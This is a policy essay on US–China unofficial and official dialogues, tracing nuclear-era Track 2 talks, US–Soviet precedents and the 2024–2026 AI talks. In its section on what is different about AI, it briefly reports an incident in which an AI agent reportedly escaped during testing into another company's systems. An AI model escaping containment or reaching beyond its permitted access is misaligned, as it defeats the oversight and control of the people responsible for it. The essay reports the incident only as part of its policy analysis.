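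The experts agreed on the recommendation but not on the purpose of the talks. Roberts thought some mainly wanted to understand and reduce nuclear risks, while others wanted another platform for condemning American weapons programmes. Neither purpose might have persuaded a Party leader, because China already had plenty of places to criticise the United States and did not share the Americans' sense of urgency about the risks.

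The Chinese experts seem to have had enough contact with their government. *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* (Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh, 2024), a Carter Center study, draws on interviews with several American participants. Santoro said that the Chinese participants talked to their government regularly, received suggestions about what to explore and briefed officials afterwards. Roberts said that meaningful progress was difficult unless the leaders had formally agreed that an issue was important. Reports from the dialogue could therefore reach senior officials and still have no effect.

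Yao Yunzhu, a PLA general, came about as close to policymaking as any known participant. Wheeler notes that she was one of more than 2,000 delegates to the 2007 Party Congress and reportedly helped to draft China's defence white paper of April 2013. The white paper left out the usual no-first-use pledge, which made some foreign analysts suspect a change of policy. Within a week, Yao published an essay in English explaining that nothing had changed. She had heard Americans question the pledge for years, so she could probably have predicted how they would react to its absence. She may not have expected the omission to matter, or she may have been unable to get the wording changed, but her visible contribution was to explain the decision to foreigners afterwards.

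Secrecy inside China was another barrier. Tong Zhao and Li Bin, whom Witherspoon and colleagues cite, warned in 2017 that many Chinese experts cleared for international meetings may not know about internal discussions of nuclear policy. Roberts noticed that China's deep expertise on some technical subjects seemed confined to very small groups. Scholars who came home worried about the mixing of nuclear and conventional missiles would have had to persuade military planners who did not share their plans with them.

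Officers of the Rocket Force could have carried the warning during the years when they attended. But planners who hear a warning may draw the opposite conclusion. Chinese participants said that American worries about the mixed missiles only confirmed that mixing them was wise. Christopher Twomey, who had helped run the Hawaii meetings, told Witherspoon and colleagues in 2022 that the Rocket Force was gaining influence over nuclear policy, possibly at the expense of scientists. Scientists were much easier to recruit for dialogues, so if Twomey was right, the Americans had the best access to people whose influence was declining.

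Unofficial talks may have influenced Chinese policy in one case. A series separate from the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues produced a report in 2006 with eight principles for managing a crisis. An anonymous participant told Witherspoon and colleagues that ideas from those meetings helped lead to China's Central National Security Commission, which the Party created in 2013 and which somewhat resembles the US National Security Council. No one claims as much influence for the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues, but this claim rests on that one source. Chinese leaders had also been considering such a body since the 1990s, and Xi Jinping had his own reasons for wanting one that he would chair.

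Chinese experts have continued to recommend official nuclear talks. Zhang argued in *How to Make Nuclear Dialogue Happen* (January 2024) that conditions were "now ripening". Zhang wanted unofficial experts to settle the format and content before the foreign and defence ministries of both countries began talks. Six months later Beijing suspended the official contacts it had begun in November 2023.

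### Where findings stopped in Washington

Nobody in Washington seems to have rejected the dialogue's findings as clearly as the Party did. Many offices received the findings, and staffs were briefed on them, but none had to respond. DTRA paid for the meetings but did not set policy towards China.

Unofficial meetings had also become too numerous for anyone to follow. Wheeler cites a survey that counted 269 Track 2 processes on all subjects in the Asia-Pacific in 2008, the survey's final year. That summer DTRA brought specialists in unofficial security talks together at the US Air Force Academy, and many of them had never met. Brooks and Twomey told Wheeler that a major weakness was the lack of follow-up, both between rounds and in turning "even modest ideas" into government action.

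Roberts recalls that in the dialogue's middle period, DTRA paid for research between meetings, so participants could take up a problem at one meeting and bring new work on it to the next. The dialogue also led to a joint American–Chinese study, which Dunn edited in 2012. The research between meetings then stopped, which Roberts gives as one reason the talks lost momentum.

Roberts concluded that American policy "has not been adaptive" to what the meetings revealed, and gave three examples. His admission is credible because he was one of the officials who could have changed that policy during four of those years.

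**Missile defence.** The United States kept repeating its standard assurances even after Chinese experts had explained why these did not address their concern. Interceptors built for North Korea's few missiles might also stop the few Chinese ones left after a US first strike, and better wording would not have changed that. To reassure China, the United States would probably have had to limit how many interceptors it built or where it put them. Instead, Congress deleted the word "limited" from the law on national missile defence, a change Roberts dates to 2018. In January 2019 President Trump said the goal was to destroy any missile launched at the United States, "anywhere, anytime, anyplace".

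**Mutual vulnerability.** No US president declared that the United States and China were mutually vulnerable, though Chinese participants kept requesting it. Such a declaration would have been politically damaging at home and with allies, and might have brought nothing in return. In 2020, Li Bin suggested an exchange in which the United States would promise not to undermine China's ability to retaliate, and China would promise not to seek as many weapons as the United States. This would at least have given a president something to show critics. But Li was speaking for himself, and satellite images of the new Chinese silos appeared the following summer.

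**Arms control.** Washington never developed an offer that addressed China's concerns. Chinese experts had told the Americans for years that they thought the United States had helped defeat the Soviet Union by drawing it into an arms race, and that China would not fall for the same trick. In May 2020 Marshall Billingslea, the American envoy, said publicly that the United States knew how to win such races and "how to spend the adversary into oblivion". A regular participant in the dialogues could have warned him in a single briefing how this would sound in Beijing, but he may have known and intended it as a threat.

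In two of the three cases, then, more information would not have been enough, because acting on what the Americans had learned would have meant spending money, limiting military freedom of action or losing political support. The third case looks more like neglect. Roberts says that none of the three administrations treated the strategic military relationship with China as a top priority. They designed American nuclear policy mainly around Russia and missile defence mainly around North Korea.

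Witherspoon and colleagues add that a new president can discard years of work by experts in unofficial dialogues, and they suggest timing discussions around American elections. The change from Obama to Trump did hurt, but it cannot be the main reason findings seldom reached policy, because policy did not adapt during Obama's eight years in office either.

### Why the meetings produced so few proposals

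Many findings never became proposals that a government could accept or reject, because the participants seldom got beyond explaining their positions. This was partly because they had little time and had to repeat the basic arguments for newcomers. Wheeler says they also felt obliged to begin each round by describing the state of the whole relationship. Santoro and Gromoll write that on Taiwan, each side recited its position and then moved on, "having done its duty".

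The rules that encouraged frankness also made joint texts harder to draft. A joint text would have needed approval in Beijing, and a Chinese officer would then have had to defend the official position line by line. Some organisers deliberately avoided joint conclusions. Pugwash (2019) reported that there was "no attempt to seek consensus" at a Shanghai meeting attended by Chinese and Americans, and that the organisers welcomed a range of views. Participants suggested measures, including a joint statement by the five recognised nuclear powers supporting the moratorium on nuclear tests, but officials would still have had to do most of the work of turning these suggestions into policy.

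At Roberts's workshop in 2020, Chinese experts themselves asked for a more practical approach, with joint analysis of specific problems, policy recommendations and joint publications. They also proposed working together on methods of verifying future treaties. The dialogue that might have done this work had already ended.

### Scientists and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

American and Soviet scientists were luckier with their timing. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 originally limited each country to two missile defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Its rationale was that if one country builds defences, the other will probably add missiles to overwhelm them, so both may be safer with almost no defences.

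In 1964 Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented this argument at a Pugwash conference in India. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led a smaller group that discussed such questions with Soviet scientists. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was one of the most important Soviet participants.

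The Soviet side resisted for years. In 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin still argued for missile defences when he met President Johnson. Vocabulary also caused trouble, as it later did with the Chinese. The Russian word *kontrol* means inspection, so "arms control" sounded like a scheme to inspect Soviet weapons without getting rid of any. Witherspoon and colleagues take this example from a 1992 article by the political scientist Emanuel Adler, who argued that ideas developed by American strategists and scientists gradually spread to Moscow.

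Official arms talks opened in November 1969, which gave the scientists' argument a way to influence policy. Henry Kissinger, who had attended meetings with Soviet scientists, oversaw the American side from the White House. Andrei Kokoshin, later a Russian deputy defence minister, told Adler that the Americans had started with more ideas about arms control and "we borrowed some of them". Kokoshin was in his twenties during the negotiations, so he was probably repeating what older colleagues believed.

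According to Adler, the borrowing was politically possible because Soviet experts knew and trusted the Americans urging the idea on Washington, and so felt safer promoting it at home. On mutual vulnerability, Chinese experts had less of this help, because their American counterparts conceded it only in private.

Scholars disagree about how much the meetings mattered. Adler gives most of the credit to the American community that developed the ideas. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) pays more attention to the Soviet scientists and their access to the leadership. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to want a limit on missile defences. The system they were building around Moscow could not have stopped a large attack, and the United States was about to deploy a more advanced one. The scientists probably gave Soviet leaders a respectable argument for a limit they were already coming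 to want.

### The Dartmouth Conference

The journalist Norman Cousins founded the Dartmouth Conference with President Eisenhower's encouragement, and it first met in 1960. It brought together American and Soviet public figures, including the banker David Rockefeller and Georgy Arbatov, an adviser to several Soviet leaders. The White House, the State Department and the CIA briefed the American participants before meetings and heard from them afterwards. Soviet participants had similar contacts with the Communist Party, the ministries and the KGB. Participants also wrote joint reports with recommendations for both governments, something the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues did not do regularly.

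The strongest claim for Dartmouth's influence concerns the nuclear test ban. In 1963 negotiations had stalled over how many inspections each country would allow on its territory. President Kennedy asked Cousins, who had access to Nikita Khrushchev because of the conference, to assure the Soviet leader that the Americans were acting in good faith. Khrushchev complained that they had raised their demand after he had agreed to three inspections. Cousins began packing to go home and report failure, but Khrushchev told him to sit down and said they would start again. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a test ban treaty that August.

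Witherspoon and colleagues call this the "Comprehensive" test ban treaty, but the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests. The negotiators never settled the argument over inspections that had sent Cousins to the Black Sea. Instead, they agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the other's territory. Cousins may have improved the mood at an important moment, but he did not supply the solution. He also carried a message from the president, which made him more of an envoy than an independent expert.

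Dartmouth's role in the Cuban missile crisis is less certain. Participants meeting in Massachusetts at the time suggested that the United States offer to remove its missiles from Turkey, and passed the idea to the White House through the Vatican. Philip Stewart, who later ran the conference, thinks this gave Kennedy a "nudge", but Kennedy and his advisers were already discussing the same trade. Much of the evidence for Dartmouth's influence comes from people like Stewart and Cousins and from a history by the Kettering Foundation, which paid for the conference.

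Dartmouth also had many of the problems that Americans later met in Beijing. Soviet participants recited the party line, so the organisers confined the recitals to the first hour of plenary sessions. After a dispute over the Middle East in 1977, Soviet leaders barred one of the conference's working groups for seven years from meeting without official supervision. But the conference continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when Washington cut off most official contacts. Witherspoon and colleagues think private funding helped it survive, and the end of the DTRA series, which the Pentagon both funded and stopped, supports their view.

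### The seismic monitors of 1986

Another group of scientists made more direct progress on the inspection problem. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic monitors near each country's nuclear test site. Within two months American seismologists were recording seismic data in Kazakhstan. The physicist Thomas Cochran led the project on the American side, and another physicist, Frank von Hippel, had helped develop the idea with Soviet colleagues. Their most important partner was Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy who advised Mikhail Gorbachev.

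The monitors could measure how well seismic waves travel through the local rock, which affects how small a test outsiders can detect. Their presence also showed that Soviet authorities would let Americans work close to one of the country's most secret military sites. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests the previous August and wanted the United States to do the same. One of the Reagan administration's objections was that it could not reliably verify a ban, and the scientists' project directly challenged that claim.

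The US and Soviet governments were not negotiating on testing when the project began. Formal talks opened in November 1987, and in 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites. In 1990 they agreed on new verification rules for an older treaty. The scientists had helped show that foreign monitoring was practical, but the United States kept testing until 1992. Soviet military secrecy also persisted, and when Soviet tests resumed in 1987, the American scientists had to switch off their instruments during the explosions.

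Evangelista treats the project as strong evidence that scientists working across borders influenced Soviet policy. He also argues that outsiders find it difficult to influence a highly centralised government, but that policy can change very quickly once they win over the leader, a point that applies to China. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth put more weight on Soviet economic decline, which gave Gorbachev strong reasons to seek agreements whatever the scientists said. Gorbachev was also accepting inspections elsewhere, including under a 1986 agreement on observing military exercises in Europe. Velikhov's project fitted a policy that was already becoming more open, so the project's separate effect is hard to measure.

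### Which differences mattered

| Case | Access to leaders | Official talks | Technical question | Nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Cousins met Kennedy and Khrushchev | Under way since 1958 | How to detect underground tests; negotiators avoided it | Large American lead |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Scientists advised both governments | Began in 1969 | Whether more missiles could overwhelm defences | Roughly equal |
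| Seismic monitors, 1986 | Velikhov advised Gorbachev | Began in 1987 | How well outsiders could detect tests | Roughly equal |
| Beijing and Hawaii dialogues, 2004–2019 | Experts reported to officials, but Party leaders rejected their main advice | No regular talks | What American defences could do to Chinese missiles; no joint study | Large American lead |

Rough parity probably helped with the 1972 treaty, because each country could accept similar limits. But parity was not essential to every agreement, since the United States had far more weapons than the Soviet Union in 1963. Official talks did not always have to come first either, as the seismic project shows. In all three Soviet cases, though, unofficial participants could reach a leader who already wanted some kind of agreement. The Chinese experts had no leader who wanted official nuclear talks. The US presidents who wanted talks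 were unwilling to accept what China asked for in return.

China's own record supports this. Li Bin credits expert exchanges with helping to prepare the 1996 test ban treaty. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment, he says they also proved important at the 1995 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. At that time, diplomats had a text to finish and technical questions that scientists could help them answer. China's arsenal was much smaller than America's then, too.

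The comparison has two limitations. First, the Soviet cases are famous because they seem to have worked, and people have forgotten many other meetings that led nowhere. Second, Soviet officials wrote memoirs and gave interviews after 1991, and researchers gained access to some of the archives, whereas Chinese participants' reports to their government remain secret. Some findings may therefore have reached policy in Beijing without outsiders noticing, although that would not change the outcome of the advice on official talks.

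The later history of US–Russian relations is another reason not to expect too much from expert contacts. The Dartmouth Conference had met 145 times by 2021, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following year. Santoro observes that the American and Russian expert communities "neither prevented nor limited" the collapse of relations, and concludes that unofficial talks are most useful when they prepare the way for official ones. But decades of official arms talks between Washington and Moscow did not prevent the collapse either. Witherspoon and colleagues favor restarting the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues without requiring official talks first, partly because Dartmouth's benefits took time to appear. That is a weak argument by itself, since Cousins was carrying messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev within three years of the first Dartmouth conference, while the talks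 with China had fifteen years to produce results.

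## What the AI talks show about the precedent

Unofficial US–China talks on AI began in 2019 and officials first met in May 2024, so there is now some history to test how well the nuclear and cyber record applies to AI. If that record is a good guide, experts will need years to sort out their terms, and official talks will begin when both governments want something from them, whether or not the experts are ready, and will be easy to interrupt.

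### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI in national security since 2019. Their teams meet in neutral countries. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the official 2024 talks, lists the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders.

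This design avoids some of the problems that hurt the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues. The Pentagon can't end the series to pressure China, and neither team needs a visa from the other country or approval to host. By 2024 the dialogue had lasted through the pandemic and two American administrations. The Chinese government could presumably still stop it by refusing to let the Chinese team attend.

The Berggruen Institute also has hopes for such talks. In *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, Gardels, one of the institute's founders, presented dialogue as a path towards a code of conduct for AI in war.

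By early 2024 the two teams had agreed that weapons using AI should comply with international law, including the rules against attacking civilians and against causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They also agreed that such weapons need appropriate human oversight, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments could accept all of this without giving up any weapons, because each could decide for itself how much oversight is "appropriate".

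The teams also started a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich on 18 February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, which included "lethality", "autonomous weapons systems" and the interaction between humans and machines. They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published rather than trying to write shared ones, much as the Hawaii meeting of 2011 had set American and Chinese definitions side by side. Nobody in Beijing has to approve a comparison of published texts, and officials can check it themselves. But the method only works for words that both governments have already defined, which excludes much of the newest technology.

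Participants make fairly modest claims for the dialogue. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference, R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or fifty-page studies of every question. Unofficial groups can do that work, and governments can then use the ideas or deny any connection with them. He did not think a Track 2 dialogue could ever claim more access than official talks, and hoped only that it could supply better ideas.

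Ryan Hass of Brookings, who has also taken part for seven years, described progress as "very jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden improvements. He may well be right, but such uneven progress makes the dialogue hard to judge from outside, because a run of meetings without results would look the same whether or not a breakthrough was coming.

### The military talks in Thailand

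Another group met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the first official AI talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* does not name the host institutions. It relies on two American participants: an anonymous former senior official and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. This dialogue series began to cover AI around 2018.

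The former official said the Chinese participants had wanted to discuss broad principles, and the Americans used scenarios to show them that principles were not enough. In one scenario, an algorithm's mistake causes a weapon belonging to "Green-Land" or "Blue-Land" to hit the other country's aircraft and kill the pilot. The participants quickly saw that the victim's government would not believe the strike was unintended. The country at fault would have to show that it had done serious work on safety and testing before the accident.

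This differs from the attribution problem in the cyber talks because everyone knows whose weapon it was, but people disagree about whether anyone meant to fire it.

The former official called the exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". Americans made similar claims about what Chinese participants learned in the nuclear talks, usually with no Chinese account to check them against. In this case there is some Chinese evidence. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, warned that a government could easily mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate. The article doesn't give the source of the idea, but it shows that at least one well-placed Chinese expert is now making the argument in public.

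The group then worked on standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine a failed weapon, so the American participants wanted a standard that would give each side some confidence that the other would find the cause of a failure and fix it before returning the weapon to service. The Americans met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to report back to them.

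In one exchange about error rates, a Chinese participant suggested a "75% safety level" and, when the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, asked whether one American would die. The former official thought this might have been a joke. Even as a serious proposal, it would have meant little until the participants agreed on what to count, because a weapon that fails once in four firings is far more dangerous than one that fails once in four wars.

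### Official talks, 2024 to 2026

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and the delegations met in Geneva the following May. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

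Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's science and industry ministries took part in a supporting role, which complicates this picture. It suggests that the two sides differed more over the purpose of the talks. China saw them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The PLA's 2017 proposal for nuclear talks that would also cover politics and the economy had failed because of much the same disagreement.

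Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, was kinder in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He conceded that the meeting produced no significant results but said the two sides had identified areas of risk that needed more work. Brookings had published a list of suggested topics only weeks earlier, so the officials did not lack ideas. But they had failed to agree on an agenda before they arrived, and the experts could not do that for them.

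After Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024, the two governments held no further formal talks on AI risks until 2026, when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May and agreed with Xi to start an intergovernmental dialogue. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. China's announcement gave no agenda. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

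A technical development best explains the timing. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. CICIR, the Chinese institute from the cyber dialogue, cited Mythos in an essay published as Trump's visit began, and argued that only the United States and China could lead the world towards effective rules.

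The September exchange took place alongside trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a China–US AI Dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents among the results. The two militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

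The two governments used different names for the dialogue in their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for the technology, and expected the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese announcement used "AI" and "in November 2026". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence".

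On 10 November Bessent gave a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs its own unofficial dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the new dialogue, in which the two sides would share methods for testing models. They had agreed to set up the incident channel but had not yet done so. A fuller version of the story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

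American and Chinese accounts of the 19 November meeting in Shenzhen differ on what the presidents agreed. Bessent told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second rule is narrower and would allow a drone to choose a target by itself as long as a person had launched the wider operation. AsiaOne reported the interview in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

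In Xinhua's Russian-language report of the meeting, Xi says the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and always keep AI under human control. This is broader than Bessent's version, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's view rather than as an agreement between the presidents.

Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) put more emphasis on how far apart the two leaders were. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the military understanding would work.

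As of early December, there is no public sign of a separate November session of the AI dialogue. The presidents' conversation may have counted as the promised exchange. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Where the 2024 statement came from

The November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is the best candidate in the AI talks for an idea that passed from unofficial dialogue into official policy. It affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Earlier that year, Brookings had reported that its American and Chinese teams agreed on almost the same point. The teams had worked discreetly, partly to give the two governments the confidence to discuss such questions directly.

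Hass and Edelman did not claim credit for the statement when they looked back on the dialogue in 2026. The strongest claim of influence concerns the November 2023 summit, a year before the statement. An anonymous participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the summit's seven results without Track 2 dialogues. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials had to become comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders. Former officials helped by briefing their old colleagues "over a beer".

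This is a believable account of how an idea could reach the American government, but the participant could only hope that "the same thing happens on the Chinese side". There were also other reasons for AI to be on the agenda. ChatGPT had been public for a year, and both countries had attended Britain's AI safety summit two weeks before Biden met Xi. The presidents' staffs were very unlikely to have overlooked the subject.

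The statement itself has an even stronger rival explanation. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on using nuclear weapons, so Washington did not need experts to persuade it. The difficulty was getting China to say the same thing publicly. Sullivan writes that this took more than a year of negotiation, because the Chinese were sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. A bilateral statement would therefore show a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

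Aisafetychina instead credits the Geneva meeting with producing the statement. Sullivan's account fits the dates better, since negotiations that lasted more than a year must have begun well before Geneva. But Sullivan was defending the administration's diplomacy and had little reason to look for outsiders' influence.

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither country made its policy depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and the diplomats only had to negotiate when and where to say so. If that is right, the unofficial talks had little to change on either side.

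They may still have helped in Beijing. The Tsinghua team could have told officials that the Americans meant the sentence literally and were not trying to probe how China commands its nuclear forces. That would have been useful reassurance, but there's no public evidence that it happened. The case that unofficial work influenced official work is weaker here than for the five nuclear powers' glossary, which Chinese participants had connected to the earlier unofficial glossary.

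The statement also leaves the harder questions open, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning systems that inform it. A president with a few minutes to respond to a false warning generated by AI would still count as in control under the statement. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. According to aisafetychina, Sun wants to extend the statement to the other nuclear powers and develop more detailed methods of assessing and controlling the risks. The Brookings and Thailand groups have the sort of experience this would require.

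### Which lessons carry over

The AI talks most clearly resemble the nuclear talks in how slowly the two sides developed a shared vocabulary. Shanahan recalled that they were "talking past each other" about lethal autonomous weapons until they wrote their definitions down. Americans would say "system" where the Chinese word was translated as "platform". The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for about five years when they discussed their first six terms, and the nuclear experts had needed four or five years to reach a working understanding of theirs.

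Officials have hardly started on this work. They can operate a channel even if one side calls the events "SI incidents" and the other calls them "AI incidents," but they need to agree on what counts as an incident. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious software, one government may expect a call about it while the other considers it an ordinary police matter. The September announcements did not define "incident."

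Unofficial talks on AI have not replaced official ones, despite worries that they would. China joined official talks in 2024 while the unofficial series continued. When the official talks lapsed, Chinese experts called for them to resume. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences did so at Davos in January 2026, four months before the presidents agreed to it. Unofficial contacts have also continued. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes the third meeting in a series that began in 2023, held in Beijing that August between Chinese government agencies and American participants including the Asia Society.

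China's questions about American AI support the view that it refused official nuclear talks mainly because it saw nothing to gain from them. Before the September talks, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States sufficiently regulated its most advanced models. In the nuclear talks, it was usually the Americans who wanted to know more about what the other side was building. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange information on safety incidents and methods for testing models, without China having to accept rules written in Washington.

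The evidence is mixed on whether talks are suspended in a crisis. Neither government announced in 2024 that it was breaking off the official AI talks, but two years passed without another round, during which Trump succeeded Biden. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued in that time. This is stronger evidence that unofficial talks keep a channel open than the record of the CSIS–CICIR dialogue, which stopped for nearly two years when official cyber talks broke down.

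The renewed official contacts have so far survived some friction. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but Xi still met Trump. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the relationship further. Another large arms sale to Taiwan would be a more serious test, because China stopped nuclear contacts over such sales in 2008 and 2024. In Shenzhen, Xi warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan could badly disrupt relations.

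Experts may also have less trouble reaching the leadership than they did on nuclear weapons. In 2013 China's nuclear experts recommended official talks and the Party refused. In 2026 AI experts recommended official talks, the *People's Daily* listed AI safety as a shared challenge just before the summit, and Xi agreed. The decision matched the experts' advice this time, but that does not mean Xi followed it, as they may have been writing what they already knew the leadership wanted to hear.

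MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, to the new talks. They worry that his presence would make a technical exchange too political. The American–Soviet record suggests that it could also help, because scientists had the most success when one of them could speak to a leader who wanted an agreement.

### What is different about AI

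Governments employed the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. Hu Side, who explained the modernisation of China's arsenal to the Americans, was a former head of the laboratory that designed it. Private companies hold much of the equivalent knowledge about AI. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the risks best but only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis. Sullivan adds that the United States has many competing companies, so more people have to be in the discussion.

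This affects who can give useful answers at an unofficial meeting. Retired generals can explain how an army makes decisions, but they may not know what a company's unreleased model did in testing last week. The employees who do know may not be free to say. Companies and governments can also each block access to the models themselves. When a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 12 June the US government used an export control order to restrict foreign access to the company's most advanced models.

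An accident that Xiao describes shows why the incident channel will need to involve AI companies. An OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, reportedly escaped during testing into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Engineers at the companies would probably be the first to understand such an accident. If the companies did not tell their governments promptly, a message between the two countries' ministries would come too late.

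The speed of change is another difference, though it has not made all the early work obsolete. In 2024 Brookings suggested that officials discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids, and the use of AI to develop dangerous pathogens. Two years later Hass and Edelman named the same two subjects as the most pressing. The list of dangers seems to last reasonably well, but test methods may become outdated because a new model can have an ability that nobody thought to test for in its predecessor. Participants who meet once or twice a year can keep the list up to date but will struggle to keep up with changes in testing.

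Verification is even harder. Sullivan contrasts missiles and warheads, which have detectable signatures, with algorithms, whose full capabilities may be impossible to discern. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens a comparison of AI and arms control with the dispute over inspections that delayed the 1963 test ban. Those negotiators could at least ban the tests they could detect from a distance, but there is no established way to detect a dangerous AI model from outside.

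If China let Americans test one of its models and the model behaved well, the Americans would learn only how it responded to those tests. They would not know whether the developer had a stronger model it had not shown them, or whether it would change the tested model the next day. If the developer published the model for anyone to download, other people could change it and perhaps remove its safeguards. Human control of weapons is no easier to check, because an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it leaves the same records as one who considers each recommendation.

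The experts in Thailand were therefore working on an important problem when they discussed standards for testing, and unofficial talks have more to offer on it than they did on mutual vulnerability. By the end of the nuclear dialogues, the two sides understood their disagreement over mutual vulnerability well, and only their leaders could resolve it. The governments do not yet know what a reliable test for AI would look like, so new technical ideas could still change what is possible.

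### What to do with the precedent

Xiao makes the best case for investing more in unofficial contacts. Researchers from the two countries have fewer chances to meet than before, and they need places to compare methods without worrying that attending will disrupt their travel or cause trouble for their employers. This is a reasonable request, given the trouble Chinese participants had at American airports before 2020. Yet Xiao also believes that the main obstacles to cooperation against misuse are political, since expert groups are already discussing many of the technical questions. More expert meetings would not remove those obstacles.

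Others want a narrow official group. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take as their model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The narrow agenda did not protect the meetings from an unrelated dispute, though it may have made them easier to resume.

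MacCarthy and Schonander propose narrower talks than most others do. Specialists from the two governments would share methods of testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining over concessions or discussing chip exports. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* also recommends starting with a working group and exchanges of information that require little of either side, but it would include experts from outside government and let the cooperation grow. ChinaTalk's proposal accounts better for how much of the knowledge companies hold. Either proposal would need an agreed agenda, which the Geneva meeting lacked.

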